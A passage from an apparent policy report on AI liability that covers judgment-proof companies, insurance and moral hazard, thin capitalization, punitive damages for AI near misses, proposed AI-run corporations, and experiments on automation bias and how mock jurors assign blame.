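A negligence rule reduces the first distortion, because a careful company then pays no damages. If courts treated hiring the operators as reasonable care, it would save the company its whole expected payment of 2 percent of its assets. The operators would then be worth hiring for a company with $20 million in assets, but still not for one with $10 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) concludes instead that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Money spent on care is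 no longer available to compensate victims, so they bear part of its cost. In this example, that saves the company only about $4,000 a year.

The problem is less serious when a company's victims are its own customers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that customers who understand the risks will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives even a poor company a reason to be careful. The storage site's neighbours buy nothing from it, so they have no such influence.

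### Insurance and what the insurer can observe

The storage company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, $100 million of cover would cost $2 million a year if the company used no operators, and 90 percent of that would pay for harm the company would not have to pay for if it were uninsured. In Shavell's 1986 model, a company that is indifferent to risk never buys cover when its assets are smaller than the harm. A cautious company buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

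Suppose the company must insure for the full $100 million. If the insurer can see whether the operators are doing their job, it will charge $2 million without them and $1 million with them, so spending $400,000 on operators cuts the company's premium by $1 million. If the insurer can't tell whether they are doing their job, it charges the same premium either way, and the $400,000 saves the company nothing.

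| Situation | Yearly cost without operators | Yearly cost with operators | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, $10 million in assets | $200,000 | $500,000 | No operators |
| Uninsured, able to pay $100 million | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | Operators |
| Fully insured, premium tracks risk | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | Operators |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $2,000,000 | $2,400,000 | No operators |

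Taking less care because someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, concluded that selling liability insurance is socially desirable even though it changes incentives to take care. One reason is that insurers who cannot observe care usually leave part of the loss with the customer.

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 percent to 7 percent. With full cover, nobody would take the precaution, and the premium would be $10,000. If cover is limited to $60,000, customers still stand to lose $40,000, so the precaution saves them $1,200 on average and is worth taking. The premium falls to $4,200.

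That solution depends on the customer being able to pay the uninsured part. The storage company would hire operators only if it had $40 million of its own money at stake, but it has only $10 million. Partial cover can even slightly weaken its incentive to hire them. If it pays a $1 million premium for $50 million of cover, an accident would still bankrupt it, but it would have only $9 million left to lose. In his 2005 article, Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard.

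Much therefore depends on what an insurer can check. Shavell's 1986 article notes that an insurer may be able to verify safety devices cheaply, but not the quality of staff training. With an AI agent, an insurer could test an automatic shut-off or a limit on which valves the agent can open, but would have more trouble checking whether an operator is paying attention on a night shift. If it gave the $1 million discount to any company with a documented supervision team, companies with only nominal oversight would get the discount too, much as a record of review can satisfy a court.

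An insurer would be slow to detect this from claims, because a site with no effective supervision would have an accident only once in 50 years on average. With 100 similar customers, it would expect two accidents a year if none had effective operators and one if all did, so it might need several years of records to tell the difference.

An insurer can also investigate after an accident. Shavell's 2000 article points out that a policy that pays only if the customer took a specified level of care can restore the incentive just as well as a premium that tracks risk. But if the customer breaks the condition and the insurer refuses to pay, the neighbours can claim only against a company that has $10 million.

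### Indemnities

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. It resembles insurance, except that the party making the promise may be able to reduce the risk directly. Suppose the agent's developer, worth $5 billion, promises to pay any damages the storage company owes. If spending $400,000 on testing would halve the chance of a leak, the developer would now do it, because it would save $1 million.

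The same promise would make matters worse if only operators at the site could prevent the leak. The storage company would no longer fear losing its $10 million, and the developer couldn't see what happened in the control room. The developer could require a staffed control room as a condition of the indemnity, but, like the insurer, it would struggle to tell real supervision from nominal supervision.

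An indemnity can also shift a loss to a party that has the money to cover it but no way to prevent it. For example, a manufacturer that stores chemicals at the site might agree to cover leaks in return for lower fees. If the manufacturer has $1 billion, the neighbours will receive their damages. But the manufacturer can't supervise the agent, and the storage company no longer has a reason to supervise it.

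The opposite failure occurs when the party that promises to cover a harm could help prevent it but cannot afford the damages. A monitoring contractor with $200,000 might agree to cover every leak it misses. Because it cannot lose more than that $200,000, halving the chance of a leak is worth only $2,000 a year to the contractor, even though its own staff are watching the agent.

Such a promise does not bind the people who are hurt. If the neighbours sued the developer and won $100 million, the storage company's indemnity would cover at most $10 million. The developer would still bear at least $90 million, so it would keep most of its incentive to prevent leaks. Weak indemnities do more damage where the law gives victims no claim against the wealthier party.

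If everyone could pay for the loss, and could observe and bargain with each other cheaply, it would hardly matter who bore it first. Whoever faced the $100 million loss would employ the operators or pay someone else to do so.

### Thin capitalization

So far the storage company has been small. A wealthy company can limit its losses in a similar way by running a risky business through a separate company that holds few assets, a practice called thin capitalization. Thin capitalization relies on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts.

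Suppose a corporation worth $1 billion owns the storage site directly. It could pay for the whole accident, so it hires the operators. If it moves the site into a subsidiary that holds $500,000 and leases its equipment, the operators are worth only $5,000 a year to the group. Borrowing has a similar effect. If the $10 million storage company borrows $9 million against its assets and pays the money to shareholders, the lender collects first after an accident, leaving $1 million for the neighbours.

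Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued against limited liability for corporate torts in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). A bank can refuse to lend to a company with little capital or charge it more, but a person who breathes gas leaking from the company's plant never agreed to become its creditor. They proposed that shareholders pay any damages the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. If a gas storage company left $90 million in damages unpaid, an investor with 1 percent of its shares would owe $900,000. The share price would then reflect the danger, which would give managers a reason to make the company safer.

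Janet Cooper Alexander replied that American courts would struggle to obtain jurisdiction over shareholders scattered across many states. Joseph Grundfest argued that capital markets would move the shares to investors whom courts could not easily reach. These objections matter most for large public companies with many shareholders, and much less for a subsidiary wholly owned by a large corporation with a known address.

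Lynn LoPucki argued more broadly in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that companies could use subsidiaries, secured loans and foreign havens to keep their assets from people with claims against them. He predicted that as these methods became cheaper, they would become common enough to defeat the liability system. James J. White answered that public companies' accounts did not show the change LoPucki described. Steven Schwarcz argued that the arrangements often cost more than they save.

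White's evidence counts against the claim that large corporate groups have emptied themselves of assets. It is weaker evidence about individual subsidiaries, because a group's consolidated accounts combine each subsidiary's assets with the parent's. Schwarcz's argument is stronger for lenders and customers, who can demand guarantees from a company with no assets, than for the storage site's neighbours, who have no contract in which to demand them.

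Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil". In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued a man who owned shares in ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that inadequate insurance and assets did not by themselves make him personally liable, and left any increase in the required insurance to the legislature.

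### Compulsory insurance, minimum assets and wealthier parties

A legislature could require the storage company to insure. This fixes both of Shavell's distortions if the insurer can observe how much care the company takes, because the company then pays for the harm it is expected to cause and saves money by reducing it. But if the insurer can't observe care, compulsory full cover removes the little incentive the company had to take it. Suppose a $50,000 alarm would also halve the chance of a leak. The uninsured company would buy it to save $100,000, but the same company with full cover and a flat premium would not.

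Even a flat insurance premium can close a business that ought to close. A site that earns $500,000 a year cannot afford a $2 million premium, so it shuts down, and its neighbours are safer even though nobody supervised it.

The legislature could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. In this example, $40 million would be enough to make the operators worth hiring. Shavell's 2005 article finds that the ideal minimum is lower than the full harm, because every increase shuts out some companies whose work is worth more than the damage it causes. A company with $10 million whose product brings $3 million of benefits a year should operate even if it causes $2 million of expected harm, but a $40 million minimum would prevent it from operating.

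In that model, when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, the best rule that lets companies meet the requirement with insurance does better than the best rule that makes them meet it with their own assets alone. Otherwise, either may be better, since an asset rule at least leaves the company's own money at risk. An asset rule needs continuing enforcement, however, because a company could show a regulator $40 million in January and pay most of it out as dividends in February.

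Making a parent company liable for its subsidiary restores the $100 million exposure. Shavell expects this to improve care if the parent can observe and control what the subsidiary does. A parent that appoints the site's managers can insist on operators, but a bank that lends to a hundred such companies may simply charge all of them more.

These remedies also have an upper limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that for catastrophic risks such as nuclear accidents, the state often has to back private insurers because the losses exceed what they can cover. If the state does not charge for that support according to risk, the company again faces a flat premium.

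Direct regulation doesn't depend on the company's wealth in the same way. A regulator could require the operators as a condition of running the site, and Shavell counts such regulation as a remedy for poor care. But the regulator would need to know which precautions to require, and a company that complied would still not pay for any harm that occurred despite them.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

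Some possible AI disasters are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging companies for the risk in advance through punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss. If an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but the same failing could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the uninsurable risk the company took.

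Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a model with a fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but bankruptcy limits the developer's expected payment to $200,000 a year. The same fault also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $5 million of harm. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million a year. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer about $50 million a year, compared with $350,000 under ordinary damages.

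As under strict liability, the developer would save no money through nominal oversight, and it would benefit as much from an effective technical precaution as from a human supervisor.

Weil acknowledges two serious limits. In a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that companies might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore base punitive damages on how much the best ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A filter that blocked only the $5 million accident would then offer little protection from punitive damages for other failures. Weil also concedes that the scheme can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely harms, because a system that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe would give no one an earlier case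 to bring.

The award would also be hard to calculate. In the example, a court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, the $1 trillion and the link between the two kinds of accident, with no past catastrophe to learn from. A tenfold error in the 1 in 10,000 estimate would change the damages from $1 billion to $100 million or $10 billion.

Solvency is a problem here too. The $10 million storage company could not pay $1 billion, so most of the award would have no effect on it. In February 2026 Weil presented a version that would help. It combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But Shavell noted in a 2000 article that American law may not allow insurance against punitive damages. Unless lawmakers changed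 that, the premium might not include the risk that the punitive damages were meant to price.

Weil's post identifies two other features of current American law that would need to change: the requirement to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants it to play a central role because he thinks it deals directly with the risks that AI companies impose on others. His case is strongest for wealthy developers whose systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones.

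### A-corps

The 2026 paper *How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every action would carry a digital credential identifying the A-corp and, through a public registry, its owners. An A-corp could not escape a claim by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority.

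The paper proposes limited liability for the owners, at least at first. It argues that they would still risk their investment, and that courts could make them pay more if they put too little money into the A-corp, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. Owners would also be liable for harm they ordered or caused through their own negligence. The paper argues that making a human pay has no deterrent value when no human could practicably have prevented the harm. It also expects limited liability to encourage people to register their agents instead of running them anonymously.

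The argument about deterrence does not account for Shavell's second distortion. An owner who cannot supervise an agent can still decide whether to use it. If an agent each year brings its owner $500,000 and causes $2 million of expected harm, full liability would lead the owner to switch it off. With limited liability, the owner might put $500,000 into an A-corp, expect to lose only $10,000 of it a year to accidents, and keep the agent running.

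Thin capitalization could cancel the gain from better identification. Suppose the storage company runs its agent anonymously, and victims can trace only one accident in ten back to it. Halving the chance of a leak is then worth $10,000 a year to the company. If it moves the agent to an A-corp that holds $500,000, victims can trace every accident, but halving the chance is worth only $5,000 a year. The A-corp improves the incentive only if it holds more than $1 million.

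*How to Count AIs* predicts that the cost of registering and funding each A-corp will discourage owners from creating large numbers of them, and that cautious trading partners will avoid A-corps with too little money. But it proposes no minimum capital or compulsory insurance. The paper recognises that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to choose a trading partner, and uses this to argue for mandatory registration. The same reasoning supports requiring a minimum level of assets or insurance.

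The paper also predicts that the AI agents in charge will be careful because they need the A-corp's money to pay for computing power. If that is right, they face the same calculation as the storage company. A court can take only what the A-corp has, so liability for a $100 million accident would be no worse for the agents than liability for a $500,000 one. The owner can further reduce the amount at risk by withdrawing profits.

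LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mainly for crime. *How to Count AIs* replies that registered A-corps would make wrongdoing easier to trace, and it allows for stronger veil piercing or even unlimited liability if experience shows a need. Waiting for experience is risky because nobody may be able to pay for the first large accident. The proposed registry could record each agent's spending limit, so it could also record how much insurance its A-corp holds. Insurers would then have a reason to ask who, if anyone, was supervising the agent.

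## Experiments on accountable reviewers and on how people assign blame

The economic models had to assume how often human reviewers catch errors. Psychologists have measured this in the laboratory and tested whether reviewers catch more when they must answer for the result. In other experiments, researchers ask ordinary people, often as mock jurors, whom they blame when a human and a machine are both involved in a mistake. Professionals who know what jurors punish can adapt to it, but not always by checking the machine's work more carefully.

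### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicts. The hardware chain's reviewer would make an omission error by overlooking a dangerous answer that the filter had not flagged, and a commission error by approving an answer because a checking tool had wrongly marked it as safe.

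*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button at points along a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

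The aid failed at 12 of the 100 events. At six of these, it gave no alert, and students who had the aid caught about 59 percent of the events, compared with 97 percent for students who had never had it. At the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, so knowing that a machine makes mistakes was not enough to make them check it. They also responded correctly to more events overall than the unaided students, about 89 compared with 84. An employer who looked only at the total would keep the aid and might never learn how poorly its staff supervised it.

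### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed a similar flight task. The researchers told some of them that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or a narrower part of the job, such as their speed or how well they tracked the target. A comparison group did not have to justify anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors.

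People have limited attention, so it matters what they are held accountable for. A student who expects questions about tracking has a reason to watch the target and neglect the gauges. Similarly, if the hardware chain judges its reviewer by conversations cleared per hour, the reviewer is accountable but has little reason to stop and check an answer about a heater.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people and no automation, forecasters who were held accountable for being right were more accurate than those held accountable for reasoning well. Strict liability also depends only on the outcome, so the result slightly favours it over negligence as a way to encourage accurate review. But forecasters find out whether their predictions came true, and a reviewer may never hear about a missed error.

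The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may simply do both, so this does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking. Pilots also already risk their licences, and sometimes their lives, if they fly badly, so the prospect of an interview may have added little.

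Accountability helped again in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, which gave 52 students a simulated combat task and an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were held accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

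### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies require of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. A policy that requires it anyway can make a flawed algorithm seem safe, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the system they chose. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he wanted the public to be able to review both before the system goes into use.

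In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, but they think better design, training and organisation can make oversight effective.

Green's conclusion leaves open how much of the problem is lack of ability and how much is lack of effort. A bonus or the threat of liability might get reviewers to look for errors they are able to spot, but neither will help reviewers who cannot recognise the errors. More recent experiments vary the rewards to separate the two causes.

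### Bonuses, penalties and planted errors

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a model of a rational reviewer who can accept an AI's answer or work one out. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> be the AI's chance of being right, *P*<sub>H</sub> the reviewer's chance, *λ* the cost of the effort, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. The reviewer accepts the AI's answer when

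*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

Suppose a reviewer gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and can give up 2 points' worth of effort to work carefully and be right 85 percent of the time. The reviewer will instead accept an AI's answers if the AI is right at least 75 percent of the time. Raising the penalty to 90 points lifts that threshold to 83 percent. Liability could raise the threshold in the same way, but only if a wrong answer is likely to be penalized. If only one wrong answer in 100 is, the expected penalty for a wrong answer falls to 0.9 points and the threshold to about 67 percent.

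Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses rather than penalties. They asked 180 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with an AI's help. Participants had five minutes for 30 images and could accept the AI's answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

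| Bonus for solving an image | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| On every image | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Paying the bonus on every image made people look far more independent but slightly reduced their accuracy. When participants gave the AI's answer, they probably sometimes agreed with it, but they also admitted choosing to solve images just to collect the bonus. A manager counting independent reviews would have seen a large improvement, and an injured customer's lawyer would have found records that appeared to show careful work. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent on images where people tended to outperform the AI, but participants finished fewer images and reported more mental strain.

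Paying reviewers more for accuracy does not always help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. The bonus did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, which suggests that lack of effort was not the problem. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on hiring with AI, compared reminding people of their responsibility with warning them about errors in the system, and concluded in favour of the warnings. Unlike a reminder of responsibility, a warning tells reviewers what errors to look for.

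Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend Bastani and Cachon's result on the rising cost of vigilance to any scheme that pays reviewers only according to how often the final answer is right. In a simple version of their model, a reviewer who gives a fraction *e* of full attention catches that fraction of the AI's errors, and the effort is as unwelcome to the reviewer as losing *e*²/2 dollars. If the reviewer earns *R* dollars for each correct final answer and the AI errs with probability *p*, the reviewer does best by choosing *e* = *R* × *p*. To get half of the reviewer's attention, an employer must offer $50 per correct answer when the AI errs 1 percent of the time, and $5,000 when it errs 0.01 percent of the time. More elaborate accuracy-based schemes may cost less, but the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

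The proof assumes that an employer cannot charge the reviewer money. Fines would avoid huge payments for correct answers, but each fine would have to be as large as the reward it replaced. At an error rate of 0.0001 percent, the fine for each missed error would have to be $500,000. Few employees could pay that, so the reviewer would be judgment-proof, like the storage company.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If 5 percent of answers contain a planted error and each catch earns $10, the reviewer again gives half of full attention, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This costs an average of 25 cents per answer, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. The planted errors also let the employer, and perhaps a court or insurer, measure the catch rate. But they must resemble real errors, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and check other answers less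 carefully.

### Feeling responsible without a real choice

Some oversight systems prevent mistakes by limiting what the human can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how such limits affect people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten videos of drone flights. When a drone ran into trouble, participants had seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. For some groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The last flight ended in a crash whatever participants chose.

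People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had less influence over the crash and knew less about it. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Their views of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. The abstract reports no change between groups, but the results report a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

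The group with one action also made the best decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI had left them the correct action. Limiting them to it made the drone safer but reduced the supervisor's role. If the AI had been wrong, they could have rejected its choice but not picked a better one, and participants rarely rejected every action.

A company could therefore preserve its staff's sense of responsibility by leaving them a second button, even if neither button would prevent the accident. Faas and colleagues warn against such false choices. Their participants did feel less responsible when they really lost control, with only one action left. This suggests that telling powerless supervisors they are accountable may not convince them, though it may still persuade a court to blame them.

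### Blame when drivers share control with a car

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how the public assigns blame. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car, and a secondary driver could override the primary driver's decisions. Each could be a human or a machine. In some cases only one driver made a mistake, for example when the secondary driver wrongly overrode a safe decision. In others both did, when the primary driver chose a dangerous course and the secondary driver failed to correct it.

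When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national laws might regulate automation better. However, real juries have sometimes held carmakers liable as well as drivers.

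The human supervisor of a self-driving car has a reason to pay attention, because failing to correct the car brings blame. But if the supervisor wrongly overrides the car, only the supervisor has made a mistake. A supervisor who is unsure whether the car has seen a pedestrian may learn that doing nothing at least means sharing the blame with the car. The manufacturer might learn to keep a human in the car, since that person's lapse can draw blame away from its product. Both reactions would help to create Elish's moral crumple zone.

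### Mock jurors and physicians who use AI

Researchers have studied liability more directly in medical experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged the physician's liability.

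When the AI recommended standard treatment, physicians who followed the advice faced less liability than those who rejected it. But when it recommended nonstandard treatment, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no similar protection. A cautious physician would therefore learn to defer to the AI when it recommends standard treatment. When it recommends nonstandard treatment, neither choice is clearly safer in court, so the physician has more freedom to decide what is best for the patient and a stronger reason to write down why.

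*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to countries where court-appointed experts decide such cases. Experts might see good medical reasons to reject an AI's advice where a lay juror would not, but they might also treat agreement with a respected system as evidence of competent care.

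The AI's advice can also be evidence against a physician. In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published a randomized study about radiologists in *NEJM AI*. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In one group, the radiologist used no AI. In the others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or caught it, and some participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

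When the AI detected something the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of participants held the radiologist liable. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when the AI also missed it. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI correctly finds could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

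This pattern encourages radiologists to follow the AI instead of using their ability to catch its errors. A radiologist who reported everything the AI flagged would avoid the most damaging kind of evidence, but if only five of every 100 flagged scans showed a real abnormality, 95 people would be sent for unnecessary tests. When the AI flags nothing, a radiologist who also finds nothing has some protection, and so has less reason to look again.

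AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving participants the AI's error rates reduced their tendency to judge the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with it. If an AI often raises false alarms, a reasonable person has grounds to reject a flag. A hospital that keeps records of the AI's errors can protect radiologists who use their own judgment, if the court lets the jury see those records.

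In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested whether mock jurors judge a radiologist's error differently if the radiologist read the scan twice. They recruited nearly 300 mock jurors, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice.

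A cautious radiologist would learn to read each scan twice and document having done so. This could improve care if the radiologist forms an independent opinion before seeing the AI's result, much as Htin suggests for judges who use risk scores. But jurors would also favor a radiologist whose second reading took two seconds, if the record made it look genuine.

These figures can replace some of the invented ones in the earlier example of the hardware chain. That example assumed that a record of review would cut the chain's chance of losing a negligence case from 80 percent to 5 percent. With 75 and 53 percent instead, and the same $20,000 loss, the expected costs per answer are:

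| Share of answers that are harmful | No reviewer | Nominal reviewer ($2) | Real reviewer ($15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150.00 | $108.00 | $68.00 |
| 0.1% | $15.00 | $12.60 | $20.30 |
| 0.01% | $1.50 | $3.06 | $15.53 |

Real review is now the cheapest choice when 1 percent of answers are harmful, because paperwork alone gives the chain less protection. As the AI improves, the chain switches to nominal review and then drops review altogether. The comparison is loose, since the jurors were judging a physician who had read a scan once or twice, not a company with or without a reviewer. But it shows that negligence law need not favour nominal oversight if juries give only moderate credit for a record of checking.

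### Years of monitoring and real lawsuits

The laboratory tasks packed supervision into a short session with frequent failures. Skitka's students faced 12 failures in a little over an hour. A reviewer who reads 500 answers a day from an AI that makes harmful errors 0.01 percent of the time will face one about every 20 working days. The effect of expecting an interview the same afternoon may not last through a month, or ten years, of correct answers.

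Habit may make the problem worse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which getting direct answers from systems led people to rely on them more over time. That reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong guidance.

The person asking for an explanation is also much closer in an experiment than in most jobs. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that earlier studies had an authority figure present and that nobody knew how long the effects lasted. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview straight afterwards. Even without an authority figure present, the two groups shared different amounts of resources and achieved different scores. But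 the game did not test whether players would catch a dangerous error. Unlike the interview, a lawsuit may arrive years after the decision, and if the person sued is an employee, the company or its insurer will usually pay.

Wilkins also cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people do not know their audience's views. Jurors' views on medical AI are becoming easier to predict. A radiologist who expects them to side with the AI may put less effort into judging the scan and more into making a choice that is easy to defend.

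Vignettes leave out most of what happens in a trial. Participants read a short account, usually alone, and already know that the patient came to harm. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case with one another. Some vignettes also ask people to judge work they only imagine doing. In one study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined approving bank loans with an AI or a colleague, but had no loan files to check and no job at risk. They then learned that their team had made mistakes and divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

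AJMC (2026) notes that the 2026 radiology study cannot be used to predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's views of AI are changing quickly, so the study's percentages may soon be out of date.

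Mock-juror results can still influence professionals even if they don't predict verdicts exactly, because lawyers settle many claims based on what they think a jury would do. Sheppard told Radiology Business that results like these could help hospitals decide whether to buy an AI product, how their doctors should work with it, and whether to settle a case. A hospital could therefore require a second reading to reduce liability before anyone knows whether it helps radiologists find more brain bleeds.

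## What liability and insurance did in other industries

Legislatures and courts have changed who pays for accidents in several dangerous industries, and economists have measured how companies and drivers responded. A fall in accidents after a new law doesn't by itself show that the law caused it, because accidents may already have been falling. The better studies also follow a similar group that the change did not affect, or affected only later.

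### Companies that could not pay

An oil or gas well can pollute groundwater if it isn't plugged with cement when production ends. A small Texas company could avoid the cost of plugging by collecting the last of a well's revenue, closing down and leaving the well to the state. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) cites a report that Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on the industry in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had gone out of business with no assets.

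A 2001 law required every Texas producer to hold a bond, which pays the state if the company disappears and leaves environmental damage behind. Almost all the companies with bonds bought them from insurers, who charged according to risk. A company with up to ten wells could cover them with a $25,000 bond, which cost $500 a year at a typical rate of 2 percent and $3,750 at 15 percent, a rate for companies with weak finances or poor safety records.

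Each company had to comply with the rule when its yearly licence came up for renewal, on a date it could not choose. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares companies that renewed shortly before the rule took effect with those that renewed shortly after. According to the online appendix, about 10 percent of companies would have left the industry anyway, and the rule caused another 5 to 6 percent to leave. In the year of the change, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of companies left, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth. Small companies that stayed cut production by about 5 percent. The number of unplugged wells that departing companies left behind fell from about 16 a month to 3, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent.

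The estimate for departures is the most reliable of these, because the renewal dates sorted similar companies almost at random. The environmental figures come mainly from comparing earlier and later years, so another change in regulation at about the same time could explain part of them. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers hardly changed, so a general improvement in the industry is an unlikely explanation. It also reports that the small drillers with the worst records left the market, so some of the improvement came from dangerous businesses closing, as Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies predicts, and some from the rest taking greater care.

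The bonds had an advantage over ordinary liability insurance because an insurer that paid a claim could demand the money back from the producer, so a company that still had assets did not escape the loss. But the bonds were small. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging one well at $20,000 to $180,000. At those prices, plugging ten wells would cost at least $200,000, eight times the $25,000 bond.

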